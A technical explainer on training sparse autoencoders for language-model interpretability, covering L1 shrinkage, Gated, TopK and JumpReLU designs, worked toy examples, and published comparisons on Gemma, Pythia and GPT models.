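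MSE also includes error that doesn't come from the dictionary. Gao and colleagues kept a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents but recalculated the latent values to minimise error, and both MSE and downstream loss fell noticeably. The dictionary directions hadn't changed, so this part of the error came from the encoder. A dictionary can also achieve low error with latents that mix several features.

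### Why researchers still use squared error

Squared error takes little compute to calculate, while downstream loss requires running the rest of the language model. End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Deshpande's penalty adds less time, 21% per step of SAE training, but that figure leaves out the time spent running the language model to collect activations.

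Squared error also needs no labels or choice of task. A score based on readouts depends on which readouts the researcher includes, and downstream loss depends on which tokens the test text contains, so neither is a neutral measure of importance. A feature that matters only for rare requests will have little effect on average next-token loss, just as a weak feature has little effect on variance.

Deshpande proves that if the activations and reconstructions are bounded and the ridge penalty is fixed, the squared error sets an upper limit on the distortion of every readout, and this limit falls to zero as the error does. The ambiguity arises because SAEs at useful levels of sparsity leave a substantial error, which can be distributed in many different ways.

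The practical case for MSE rests mostly on Gao and colleagues' power law. It supports using MSE to compare SAEs of the same kind, trained on the same activations and tested at the L0 they were trained for. Comparing SAEs trained with different methods also requires measuring downstream loss, because SAEs with the same MSE can increase that loss by different amounts.

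## The L1 penalty and the gated autoencoder

The SAEs of 2023 combined a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty. For one activation, their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

with every decoder direction fixed at length one. Bricken and colleagues used this recipe to break down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Cunningham and colleagues used the same loss but tied the weights, so that the direction that detects a feature is also the direction that rebuilds it. Their training runs covered 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one GPU, which made it cheap to train SAEs with many values of λ.

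### One latent under the penalty

Suppose that a feature has a value of 1 on some input, and that one latent with value *f* represents it. Its share of the loss is

$$(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the slope −2(1 − *f*) + λ to zero gives

$$f = 1-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at *f* = 0.5, half the true value. Perfect reconstruction is possible here, but it never minimises the loss. The squared error is flat at *f* = 1, so lowering *f* slightly barely increases the error but immediately reduces the penalty.

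If the feature's true value is *g*, the best latent value is *g* − λ/2, or zero if *g* is below λ/2. Raising λ therefore lowers L0 by switching off latents for weak features, but it also shrinks the values of the remaining latents. This shrinkage moves a dictionary towards higher error on the plot without changing its L0. If *k* latents are active and their directions are at right angles, it adds *k*λ²/4 to the squared error.

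Rajamanoharan and colleagues published full figures for L1-trained SAEs as part of their work on Gated SAEs. These five reconstruct the attention outputs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open Google model:

| λ | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 69.0% |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 83.0% |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 89.5% |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 92.5% |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 96.6% |

Changing λ by a factor of 9 changes L0 by a factor of 30. These values of λ apply only to the way this setup scales the activations and the error.

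Cunningham and colleagues found practical drawbacks to training with no L1 penalty and to training with a large one. They edited latents in Pythia-410M to change which name the model predicted at the end of a sentence. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer edits than principal components, but a dictionary trained with no penalty did not have this advantage. Dictionaries trained with a larger penalty had worse reconstructions, so they couldn't bring the model's predictions as close to the target, however many latents the researchers edited.

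### How much L1-trained SAEs shrink

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) measured shrinkage in SAEs for the six layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and an L0 between 13 and 81. Reconstructions were on average 84 to 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the last.

Wright and Sharkey used an L1 coefficient of 0.002 and averaged the squared error over the 512 entries of the activation. This is equivalent to a λ of about 1 on the summed error, so the formula predicts that each latent loses about 0.5 from its value.

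The formula was tested by adding an adjustable scaling factor to each latent and fine-tuning without the penalty. Weak latents needed more scaling up than strong ones, as the formula predicts, since a fixed subtraction takes a larger share of a small value. The absolute increase in each latent's value was almost uncorrelated with its strength (−0.08), which also fits the formula. But the one-latent derivation explains only part of the pattern, because frequently active latents needed considerably more correction than rare ones, and the formula has no term for how often a feature occurs.

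A length ratio also exaggerates shrinkage, because squared error alone already favours reconstructions that are somewhat too short. Rajamanoharan and colleagues allow for this with the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]}$$

Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that a single scaling factor can achieve. If γ is 1, rescaling can't reduce the error, and if it is below 1, the reconstructions are too short. Suppose an activation has length 1 and its reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. If the reconstruction has length 0.9, γ is 0.81/0.81 = 1, so there is no shrinkage. If it has length 0.8, γ is 0.64/0.72, or about 0.89.

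For the five attention SAEs in the table, γ falls steadily from 0.895 at the highest L0 to 0.715 at the lowest. Shrinkage is therefore greatest in the sparsest L1-trained SAEs, and the L1 curve drops more steeply at low L0 than it would if the penalty only selected latents.

### One threshold for two jobs

ReLU causes a separate problem. Interference from other features adds noise to a latent's score. The latent's activation must be unaffected by this noise and still have the right value when its own feature is present.

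Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a toy model that has one feature and a score for detecting it. The score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU latent with threshold *t* and scale *m* outputs *m*(score − *t*) if the score is above *t*, and zero otherwise.

With a threshold of 0, the latent has the right values when the feature is present, but it is also active on half the inputs where the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces these false positives to about 16% of the inputs without the feature, and the latent is still active on nearly all the inputs with it. But ReLU subtracts the threshold from the score, so a score of 2 now gives a value of 1. Doubling the scale restores that value to 2 but distorts the others. A score of 1.5 gives 1, and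 a score of 2.5 gives 3.

The L1 penalty does little to stop weak false positives because it adds almost nothing to the loss for values near zero. Training may therefore settle on a threshold that lets in both true and false activity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that this is why the weak activations of ReLU SAEs are so noisy.

A function that outputs zero below 1 and the unchanged score above 1 removes the same false positives and gives the correct values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues didn't test the toy model against real latents. The toy model also assumes that both the presence and the size of a feature matter, but they suspect that most features are essentially yes-or-no, with the size reflecting the model's confidence.

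### The gated encoder

A Gated SAE uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide its value. The gate path computes a score for each latent:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$$

The gate is 1 if the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. The magnitude path has the form of an ordinary ReLU encoder:

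$$\mathbf{f}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

Multiplying the two gives the latent's value, which the decoder uses as usual.

The two paths share their encoder directions, because two separate matrices would give the SAE 50% more parameters. Row *i* of the magnitude matrix is row *i* of the gate matrix multiplied by a learned positive number, exp(*rᵢ*). Each latent needs only two extra parameters, this scaling factor and a second bias. Sharing doesn't seem to hurt performance, since Gated SAEs with separate matrices did slightly worse in tests on a one-layer model.

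With shared directions, the two paths are equivalent to a single encoder with a different activation function. It outputs the magnitude score if that score is above a threshold

$$\theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i}\,b_{\text{gate},i}$$

and zero otherwise. For example, a gate bias of −1, a magnitude bias of 0 and a scaling factor of 1 give a threshold of 1, which is the solution to the toy problem. This function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from zero straight to the threshold value.

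### Training the gate

The obvious way to train a Gated SAE is to apply the sparsity penalty to the gates. This fails for the same reason as training on L0 directly: a gate is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a loss with three terms instead:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i(\mathbf{x})) \;+\; \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x})))\|_2^2$$

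The first term is the error of the SAE's actual output, and it trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores, which by itself would push every gate shut. The third term prevents this by requiring the gate scores to reconstruct the input well on their own. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it can change the gate scores but not the dictionary.

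The second and third terms together are the ordinary L1 loss applied to the gate scores, so the scores shrink as before. With λ = 1, the score for a feature of value 1 still settles at 0.5. But the score affects the output only through whether it is above zero, so the magnitude path can output the full value of 1. Features with values below λ/2 still lose their latents, which is how the penalty keeps the SAE sparse. The penalty also indirectly affects the magnitudes, because the two paths share directions.

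Running the decoder twice increases the computation in each training step by 50%. Total training time usually increases by much less, because collecting activations from the language model takes up much of it.

### Half the latents for the same loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two designs on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and on several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They gave the L1-trained SAEs 50% more latents to equalise training compute.

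The vertical axis of these plots is loss recovered (relative to setting the activation to zero), not MSE or variance explained. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues warn in the conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, that this score is hard to compare between parts of a model. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an SAE for the residual stream (the activation passed from layer to layer) recovered 97.15% of the loss yet raised prediction loss by 0.49 nats per token. An SAE for the attention outputs recovered only 89.5% but raised prediction loss by 0.003 nats per token, because zeroing that layer's attention outputs does little harm.

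Within one site, raw downstream loss would give the same ranking as loss recovered, but MSE might not, so the comparison doesn't strictly establish that Gated SAEs have lower squared error.

These are some of the closest matches in loss recovered between the two designs:

| Site | L0, L1-trained | L0, Gated | Loss recovered (L1-trained / Gated) | γ (L1-trained / Gated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B layer 20, residual stream | 27.8 | 12.3 | 97.15% / 97.14% | 0.879 / 0.997 |
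| Gemma-7B layer 20, attention | 97.3 | 55.2 | 92.52% / 92.72% | 0.878 / 0.994 |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 16, MLP output | 79.8 | 38.3 | 78.44% / 78.41% | 0.919 / 0.993 |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 16, attention | 63.0 | 20.8 | 81.78% / 81.80% | 0.868 / 0.993 |

The Gated SAEs use between a third and three-fifths as many latents as the L1-trained SAEs, consistent with the paper's summary that they need about half. Their γ is close to 1, while the L1-trained SAEs have a γ well below 1.

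Some of the larger gaps probably come from dead latents instead. In the residual stream at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 4.3 matched an L1-trained SAE with an L0 of 25.4. But only 39% of the L1-trained SAE's latents were alive, compared with 98% of the Gated SAE's, which left it with far fewer usable directions. The L1 penalty may not be the only cause of dead latents, since Cunningham and colleagues found many in SAEs for Pythia's MLP layers even with no penalty.

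The pattern in γ also has exceptions. A few SAEs of both kinds had reconstructions that were much too long, including a Gated SAE at layer 6 with a γ of 2.56. The main text of the conference paper claims an improvement at every site, but its appendix excludes one Gemma-7B site. In the published figures, the two kinds of SAE are closest at the layer 27 MLP output, where an L1-trained SAE with an L0 of 20.5 recovered 95.0% of the loss and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovered 94.1%. More than 90% of the latents in each were dead.

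Using fewer latents would be less useful if those latents were harder to understand. Five raters for Pythia and seven for Gemma judged whether latents were interpretable, 342 in total, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 (no) to 2 (yes), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds are similarly interpretable.

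### Why rescaling afterwards isn't enough

L1 causes problems besides shrinkage, so enlarging a trained SAE's latent values only partly corrects for it. Wright and Sharkey tried this with one scaling factor per latent and an adjusted decoder bias, which reduced MSE by about 6% and closed about 16% of the gap in perplexity between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Fine-tuning the decoder directions as well raised these figures to about 9% and 24%. They couldn't correct the rest by fine-tuning the encoder without the penalty, because that made the SAEs far less sparse.

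The formula for squared error helps explain why the gains are small. When all reconstructions are too short by the same factor γ, correcting their length removes an error of only (1 − γ)² times the squared length of the corrected reconstruction, or about 1.4% of that squared length when γ is 0.88. Most of the remaining error is in direction, which rescaling can't fix.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a more direct test on GELU-1L. They froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's value. The adjusted SAE had the same form as a Gated SAE but kept its original directions. This removed the shrinkage and improved the SAE a little, but most of the performance gap with the Gated SAE remained. They infer that Gated SAEs also learn better encoder and decoder directions.

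Another experiment supports this explanation. Performance fell when the decoder in the third term of the Gated loss was unfrozen, which let the shrunken gate scores influence the dictionary. Exposing the decoder to the penalty's side effects thus seems to produce worse directions, which later rescaling cannot fix.

But the rescaling test did not change which latents were active on each input, so part of the remaining gap could come from the many weak activations in L1-trained SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept that pruning these activations with little computation might close some of the gap.

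"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" also compared the dictionaries without their encoders. For each activation, a search algorithm called gradient pursuit chose up to a fixed number of latents from the trained dictionary and set their values. The best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best L1-trained one. The Gated SAEs' lead on the usual plot may therefore come more from encoders that make better use of a dictionary than from the dictionary itself.

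The best L1-trained dictionary in this test had an L0 of about 99 in training, compared with about 20 for the best Gated one. Even when the search could use only 10 latents, dictionaries trained with an L0 near 100 generally did better than those trained with an L0 near 10. A strong penalty may therefore damage the dictionary, although weak activations could also have inflated the L0 of the L1-trained SAEs.

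### Later comparisons

Gated SAEs soon lost their lead to JumpReLU SAEs, though dense latents may account for part of the gap.

Once trained, a Gated SAE with shared directions is a JumpReLU SAE, so the difference between the two must come from training. The L1 penalty is a likely cause, since JumpReLU SAEs reportedly lost most of their advantage when trained with it. L1 also seems to have hurt performance more than the ReLU did on the chess and Othello models, where SAEs with a plain ReLU encoder matched Gated SAEs when trained with *p*-annealing.

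## TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

An L1 penalty affects L0 only indirectly, by lowering all the latent values so that some reach zero. Two designs from mid-2024 control the number of active latents directly. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active on every token. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and their training loss adds the same penalty for every active latent, whatever its value.

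### Keeping the *k* highest scores

The encoder of a TopK SAE is

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

where TopK leaves the *k* highest scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is the usual one. Makhzani and Frey introduced this design in 2013 as the *k*-sparse autoencoder, and Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The activation rule already guarantees sparsity, so the main training loss is just the squared error, with no penalty and no λ.

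The toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows how the rule works. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and has no biases. The activation (4, 3) then gets scores of 4, 3 and 4.8. With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only the third latent and outputs (2.88, 3.84), the best reconstruction possible with a single latent from this dictionary.

A researcher who wants an L0 of 50 sets *k* to 50. With an L1 penalty, they would have to train several SAEs to find the right λ, which differs between layers and models. Dropping the penalty also removes the cause of shrinkage, and making latent values small and decoder directions long no longer lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues still fix the length of each decoder direction at one because this slightly reduced the error.

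In effect, TopK applies a threshold that varies from token to token. Suppose *k* is 50 and a latent scores 2 on each of two tokens. If the 50th-highest score is 1.5 on the first token and 3 on the second, the latent is active only on the first. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents' scores, which is not true of ReLU or JumpReLU.

### Reviving dead latents

A latent outside the top *k* on a token contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error gives its weights no gradient. If this happens on every token, the latent stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. They fixed most of this with two changes, the first of which was to initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction.

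The second was an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn. Let **e** be the error that the SAE leaves, **x** minus its reconstruction. AuxK takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses the decoder to build an approximation **ê** of that error. The full loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$$

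with α usually set to 1/32. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. Dead latents thus learn to represent whatever the live ones miss, until some of them score highly enough to enter the top *k*. This adds about 10% to the cost of training. In the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, which has 16 million latents for GPT-4, only 7% were dead. They contrast this with an earlier L1-trained SAE from Anthropic, in which 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

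AuxK affects the plot because it reduces the number of dead latents, which add to a dictionary's width without improving its reconstruction. In the GPT-2 tests, large numbers of dead latents made the squared error substantially worse. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that AuxK only slightly improved TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 9B at a given L0.

### TopK against the other designs of 2024

Gao and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with L1-trained ReLU SAEs, Gated SAEs and ProLU SAEs. ProLU, which Glen Taggart proposed in 2024, sets scores below a learned threshold to zero, as JumpReLU does. ProLU SAEs differ from later JumpReLU SAEs in using an L1 penalty and in how they approximate the gradient for the threshold.

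With 32,768 latents in every SAE, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0 and was about level with Gated. TopK did better still on downstream loss. In SAEs for GPT-2 small with 131,072 latents, it had the best trade-off, ahead of Gated. Its lead over ReLU in squared error also grew with dictionary width.

The comparison was fair to the other designs. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalty coefficients for each, trained the ReLU SAEs for eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens, and reset dead latents four times. The resulting SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer, so dead latents don't explain TopK's lead. The evidence on ProLU is weaker because one of its two versions never exceeded an L0 of 25, however small the penalty. The GPT-4 results agreed with those for GPT-2 small, but Gao and colleagues were less confident in the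 GPT-4 runs they used to compare downstream loss.

These results are hard to compare with those for Gated SAEs in the previous section. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the Gated and TopK comparisons match widths, measure fidelity and handle dead latents differently. For example, the Gated study gave L1-trained SAEs extra latents, while Gao and colleagues gave every design the same number. Both studies found ReLU with an L1 penalty clearly worse, but the sizes of the gaps they found can't be compared.

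Anthropic repeated the comparison in June 2024 and also found that TopK and Gated SAEs performed about equally well, and that both did much better than L1-trained SAEs on L0 and squared error. It had spent less effort tuning the TopK and Gated SAEs and hadn't implemented AuxK, so if anything the result understates their lead.

TopK also replaced ReLU in Llama Scope, a public collection of 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Base. The change reduced L0 from about 150 to about 50, while explained variance stayed the same or improved. The developers also modified TopK, which may account for some of the gain. They ranked latents by score multiplied by the length of the decoder direction, which is the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. They also varied *k* during training and converted the finished SAEs to JumpReLU.

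### Are the latents better too?

A lower error at the same L0 could come from more accurate latent values alone. Anthropic noted in its replication that removing shrinkage may cut the squared error a lot without changing the dictionary.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that TopK improves the latents themselves. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text, they found the single latent in each SAE that best predicted the answer. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs. The test used each latent's value before the activation function was applied, so TopK's advantage can't come just from removing weak activity and is probably due to better encoder directions.

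Gao and colleagues also explained latents using short token patterns. At a similar L0, the explanations for TopK latents captured over 1.5 times as much of the latents' activity as those for ReLU latents, and their precision was more than 90% as high. They take this as a sign that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. This fits the TopK rule, since weak scores rarely make the top *k*.

Anthropic staff scored 100 latents for consistency and complexity without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, and found no difference between TopK, Gated and L1-trained SAEs. But they hid each latent's weakest activations, because these look different in the newer designs and would have revealed the kind of SAE. The ratings therefore don't measure any improvement in weak activations, where the token-pattern test suggests there is one.

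An automatic score gave a similar result. Anthropic had a language model write explanations for 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs, then predict the latents' activity from those explanations. A TopK SAE with *k* = 20 and a Gated SAE scored as well as an L1-trained SAE that was sparser but had a far higher squared error. So at this level of sparsity, an SAE could have both low error and readable latents. But in a TopK SAE with *k* = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable.

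### Choosing latents and estimating their values

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active and their values. Gao and colleagues separated the two with the refinement test mentioned earlier, which keeps the decoder and the encoder's set of active latents fixed and searches for the positive values that minimise the squared error.

In the toy dictionary, refinement can correct the values of the selected latents, but it can't correct a wrong selection. With *k* = 2, the scores for (4, 3) select the first and third latents, with values of 4 and 4.8. Their directions overlap, so the reconstruction counts part of the activation twice and comes out as (6.88, 3.84), a squared error of 9. Refinement changes the values to 1.75 and 3.75, which reconstruct (4, 3) exactly. (A trained encoder would do better before refinement, because it can learn to allow for overlaps that occur often.) If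 *k* is 1 and the encoder wrongly picks the first latent, the best possible value is 4, which still leaves a squared error of 9, whereas the third latent would leave an error of 1.96.

Refinement tended to raise latent values in the ReLU SAEs, as expected if L1 had shrunk them. In the TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller, with no overall bias toward raising or lowering values. So TopK SAEs do not shrink latent values, though the values still aren't optimal.

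Even after refinement, ReLU SAEs had a higher error than TopK SAEs. This is stronger evidence than the rescaling test on L1-trained SAEs in the previous section, because refinement could change every value freely on every token, while rescaling could apply only one scale and shift to each latent. The remaining gap must come from which latents the encoder selects, the decoder directions, or both. The test held both fixed, so it can't separate their effects.

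### Changing *k* after training

Because *k* isn't a weight, researchers can change it after training an SAE. If one set of weights worked well at every *k*, they could trace the whole curve of L0 against error from a single training run, and users could choose the level of sparsity.

Ordinary TopK SAEs don't allow this. As the section on L0 described, raising *k* well above its training value makes the error much worse, which Gao and colleagues call overfitting to *k*. If *k* rises from 32 to 128, each reconstruction includes 96 more values that would have been set to zero during training. Points obtained this way make the design look worse at high L0 than it is, because an SAE trained with *k* = 128 would do better.

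Their solution, Multi-TopK, trains at two sparsity levels at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

Each term is the squared error with that number of active latents. With *k* = 32, training reconstructs each activation once from the 32 highest scores and once from the 128 highest, and counts the second error one eighth as much as the first. This was enough to make reconstruction improve steadily as the number of active latents increased, across all the values tested, including some well above 4*k*. The error at *k* itself is slightly higher, because the same weights now have to reconstruct activations from both *k* and 4*k* latents.

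Multi-TopK also made it possible to replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training. An ordinary TopK SAE reconstructs less accurately with a threshold when L0 is above its training value. With Multi-TopK, the threshold and TopK gave nearly the same error, so users could let the number of active latents vary between tokens.

This kind of change does little harm to L1-trained SAEs until all their positive latents are active. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK afterwards sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a strong penalty. Some of the standard SAE's poor reconstruction at low L0 therefore comes from training under a strong penalty, and a researcher can avoid part of it without changing the training method.

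### A threshold for each latent

The JumpReLU function outputs a score unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and outputs zero otherwise:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own positive threshold, which it learns in training. A trained Gated SAE with shared directions already has this form. What Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed was the loss, which penalises the number of active latents itself:

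$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

In the earlier example of one feature with value *g*, represented by one latent whose direction doesn't overlap with any other, keeping the latent active adds λ to the loss, while switching it off adds *g*² to the squared error. The latent should therefore be active when *g* is above √λ, and its value should then be exactly *g*, because a smaller value would raise the error without lowering the penalty. With λ = 1, a feature of value 2 gets a latent value of 2, compared with 1.5 under an L1 penalty with the same λ.

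TopK also leaves the values of active latents unchanged, but it fixes how many are active on each token. The L0 penalty instead adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, so the number can vary from token to token.

### Giving the threshold a slope

Like any loss that counts active latents, this one has zero gradient with respect to the threshold almost everywhere. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and its scores on three tokens are 0.4, 1.3 and 2. Raising the threshold to 1.1 doesn't change the loss, because the latent is still active on the second and third tokens, with the same values. If the threshold passes 1.3, the latent turns off on the second token and the loss jumps.

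Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the average loss over all possible tokens. Scores vary continuously, so even a tiny rise in the threshold switches the latent off on a tiny share of tokens. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, although the loss on any one token doesn't.

Let *p*(θ) be the density of the latent's scores at the threshold. Raising θ by a small amount δ switches off the latent on a share *p*(θ)δ of tokens. On each of them, the penalty falls by λ and the squared error rises by some amount *C*. The slope of the average loss is

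$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,C \mid \text{score}=\theta\,]-\lambda\big)\,p(\theta)$$

For a decoder direction **d** of length one, *C* = 2θ **d**·**r** − θ², where **r** is the error left when the latent is off. In the example with a single feature, **r** is θ**d**, so *C* is θ² and the slope is zero at θ = √λ, as before. Training raises the threshold when it is below √λ, where the slope is negative, and lowers it when it is above.

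The formula refers to tokens whose score is exactly θ, and a batch will almost never contain one. Instead, training uses the tokens whose scores fall inside a narrow window of width ε centred on the threshold. This is kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating a density from a sample. For a batch of *N* tokens, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\text{tokens in window}} (C-\lambda)$$

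In a batch of 1,000 tokens, with a threshold of 1 and a window of width 0.1, five tokens with scores between 0.95 and 1.05 give an estimated density of 5/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.05. If switching off the latent would add an average of 0.7 to the squared error on those five tokens, and λ is 1, the slope is 0.05 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.015. The latent reduces the error on these tokens by less than the penalty for using it, so training raises the threshold.

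The SAE computes its output with the real jump, but training uses the estimated slope to update the threshold, a method called a straight-through estimator. The sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train only to reduce squared error, as in a TopK SAE, so the penalty doesn't push latent values down.

A wide window biases the estimate because it includes tokens far from the threshold, while a narrow one makes it noisy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a very narrow window, with ε = 0.001 on activations scaled to a mean squared length of one. In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of these researchers said that hardly any scores in a batch of 4,096 tokens fell inside the window, even for the most frequently active latents. Training still worked, probably because each step moves the threshold only slightly and the noise averages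 out. Larger batches didn't noticeably help, and neither did smoother windows that give more weight to scores near the centre. The researcher suspected that using a separate window width for each latent would help.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, at several sparsity levels for each design. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE, by which point its training curve had flattened. They measured fidelity mainly by downstream loss and secondarily by FVU.

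At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than Gated SAEs. They were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. The announcement of the results describes JumpReLU as "(narrowly) state of the art", and the paper calls it a mild improvement. JumpReLU is also cheaper to train than either rival. It needs no second pass through the decoder, as Gated does, and no search for the *k* highest of 131,000 scores. (The TopK SAEs used a fast approximate search, which gave similar results to an exact one.)

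In the comparison with JumpReLU, about 40% of latents at layer 20 were dead in Gated SAEs trained with the original loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also trained Gated SAEs with a modified L1 penalty that accounts for the length of decoder directions, which removed the need to reset dead latents. The two Gated versions had similar trade-off curves, and JumpReLU beat both.

Five people then judged whether latents had a single clear meaning, answering yes, maybe or no. They rated 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. The three designs received similar ratings. With 135 latents per design, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote explanations for 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs and used them to predict activity. Its predictions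 were slightly more accurate for JumpReLU than for Gated, but accuracy varied much more within each design. It made these predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, which is easier than predicting activity on new text.

All of these results come from one model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention very similar preliminary results on Pythia but didn't publish them.

Most of the improvement may come from the L0 penalty, since JumpReLU SAEs reportedly had worse curves with an L1 penalty (see the section on L0). An L0 penalty could not be tested with an ordinary ReLU in this setup because a ReLU has no threshold to train.

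### Anthropic's training recipe

The original JumpReLU method can be hard to use. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a companion to *Sparse but Wrong*, reports that the method never worked on toy models and took about 2 billion tokens to train an SAE successfully. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and raising λ seemed to have no effect. This slow start wouldn't have affected the Gemma 2 comparison, where every SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, but it could put JumpReLU at a disadvantage in shorter runs.

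Anthropic published a different recipe in January 2025. In the table, *n* is the number of entries in an activation.

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | number of active latents | tanh of each latent's value times the length of its direction |
| Parameters trained through the jump | thresholds | all |
| Typical activation length | 1 | √*n* |
| Window width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
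| Initial threshold | 0.001 | about 1.1 |
| When λ reaches its full value | after 40 million tokens | at the end of training |
| Measure against dead latents | none during training | a small penalty on inactive latents |

The window widths aren't directly comparable, because the activations have different scales. For a model with 3,584 entries per activation, like Gemma 2 9B, a typical activation would have a length of about 60 under Anthropic's scaling. A window of 2 is about 3% of that length, compared with 0.1% in the original recipe. Far more scores should fall inside Anthropic's window, which would make the estimated slopes less noisy but more biased.

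The last row refers to what Anthropic calls the pre-act loss. For each latent below its threshold, this loss adds a small amount proportional to the gap, which pulls inactive latents back towards activity. Because it applies to almost every latent on every token, its coefficient is only about three millionths, compared with around 10 for the sparsity penalty. Anthropic found this loss extremely helpful against dead latents. Anthropic also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active per token when training begins, then raises the sparsity penalty gradually until the last step, so that every latent can learn something before the penalty becomes strong.

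The two groups disagree about which parameters should receive gradients through the jump. Rajamanoharan's team found that extending them beyond the thresholds worked less well, but Anthropic extends them to every parameter. Anthropic's wider window or tanh penalty may be what makes this work, but Anthropic says it hasn't extensively tested the individual choices, so we don't yet know which ones matter.

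According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's recipe solves the practical problems. L0 responds when the researcher changes the penalty, training doesn't need an unusual number of tokens, and the method works on toy models. Across different penalties on one toy model, the SAE's L0 tended to settle near the true number of active features, though less consistently than with an L1 penalty. This is one group's experience, but it is the most direct comparison of the two recipes so far.

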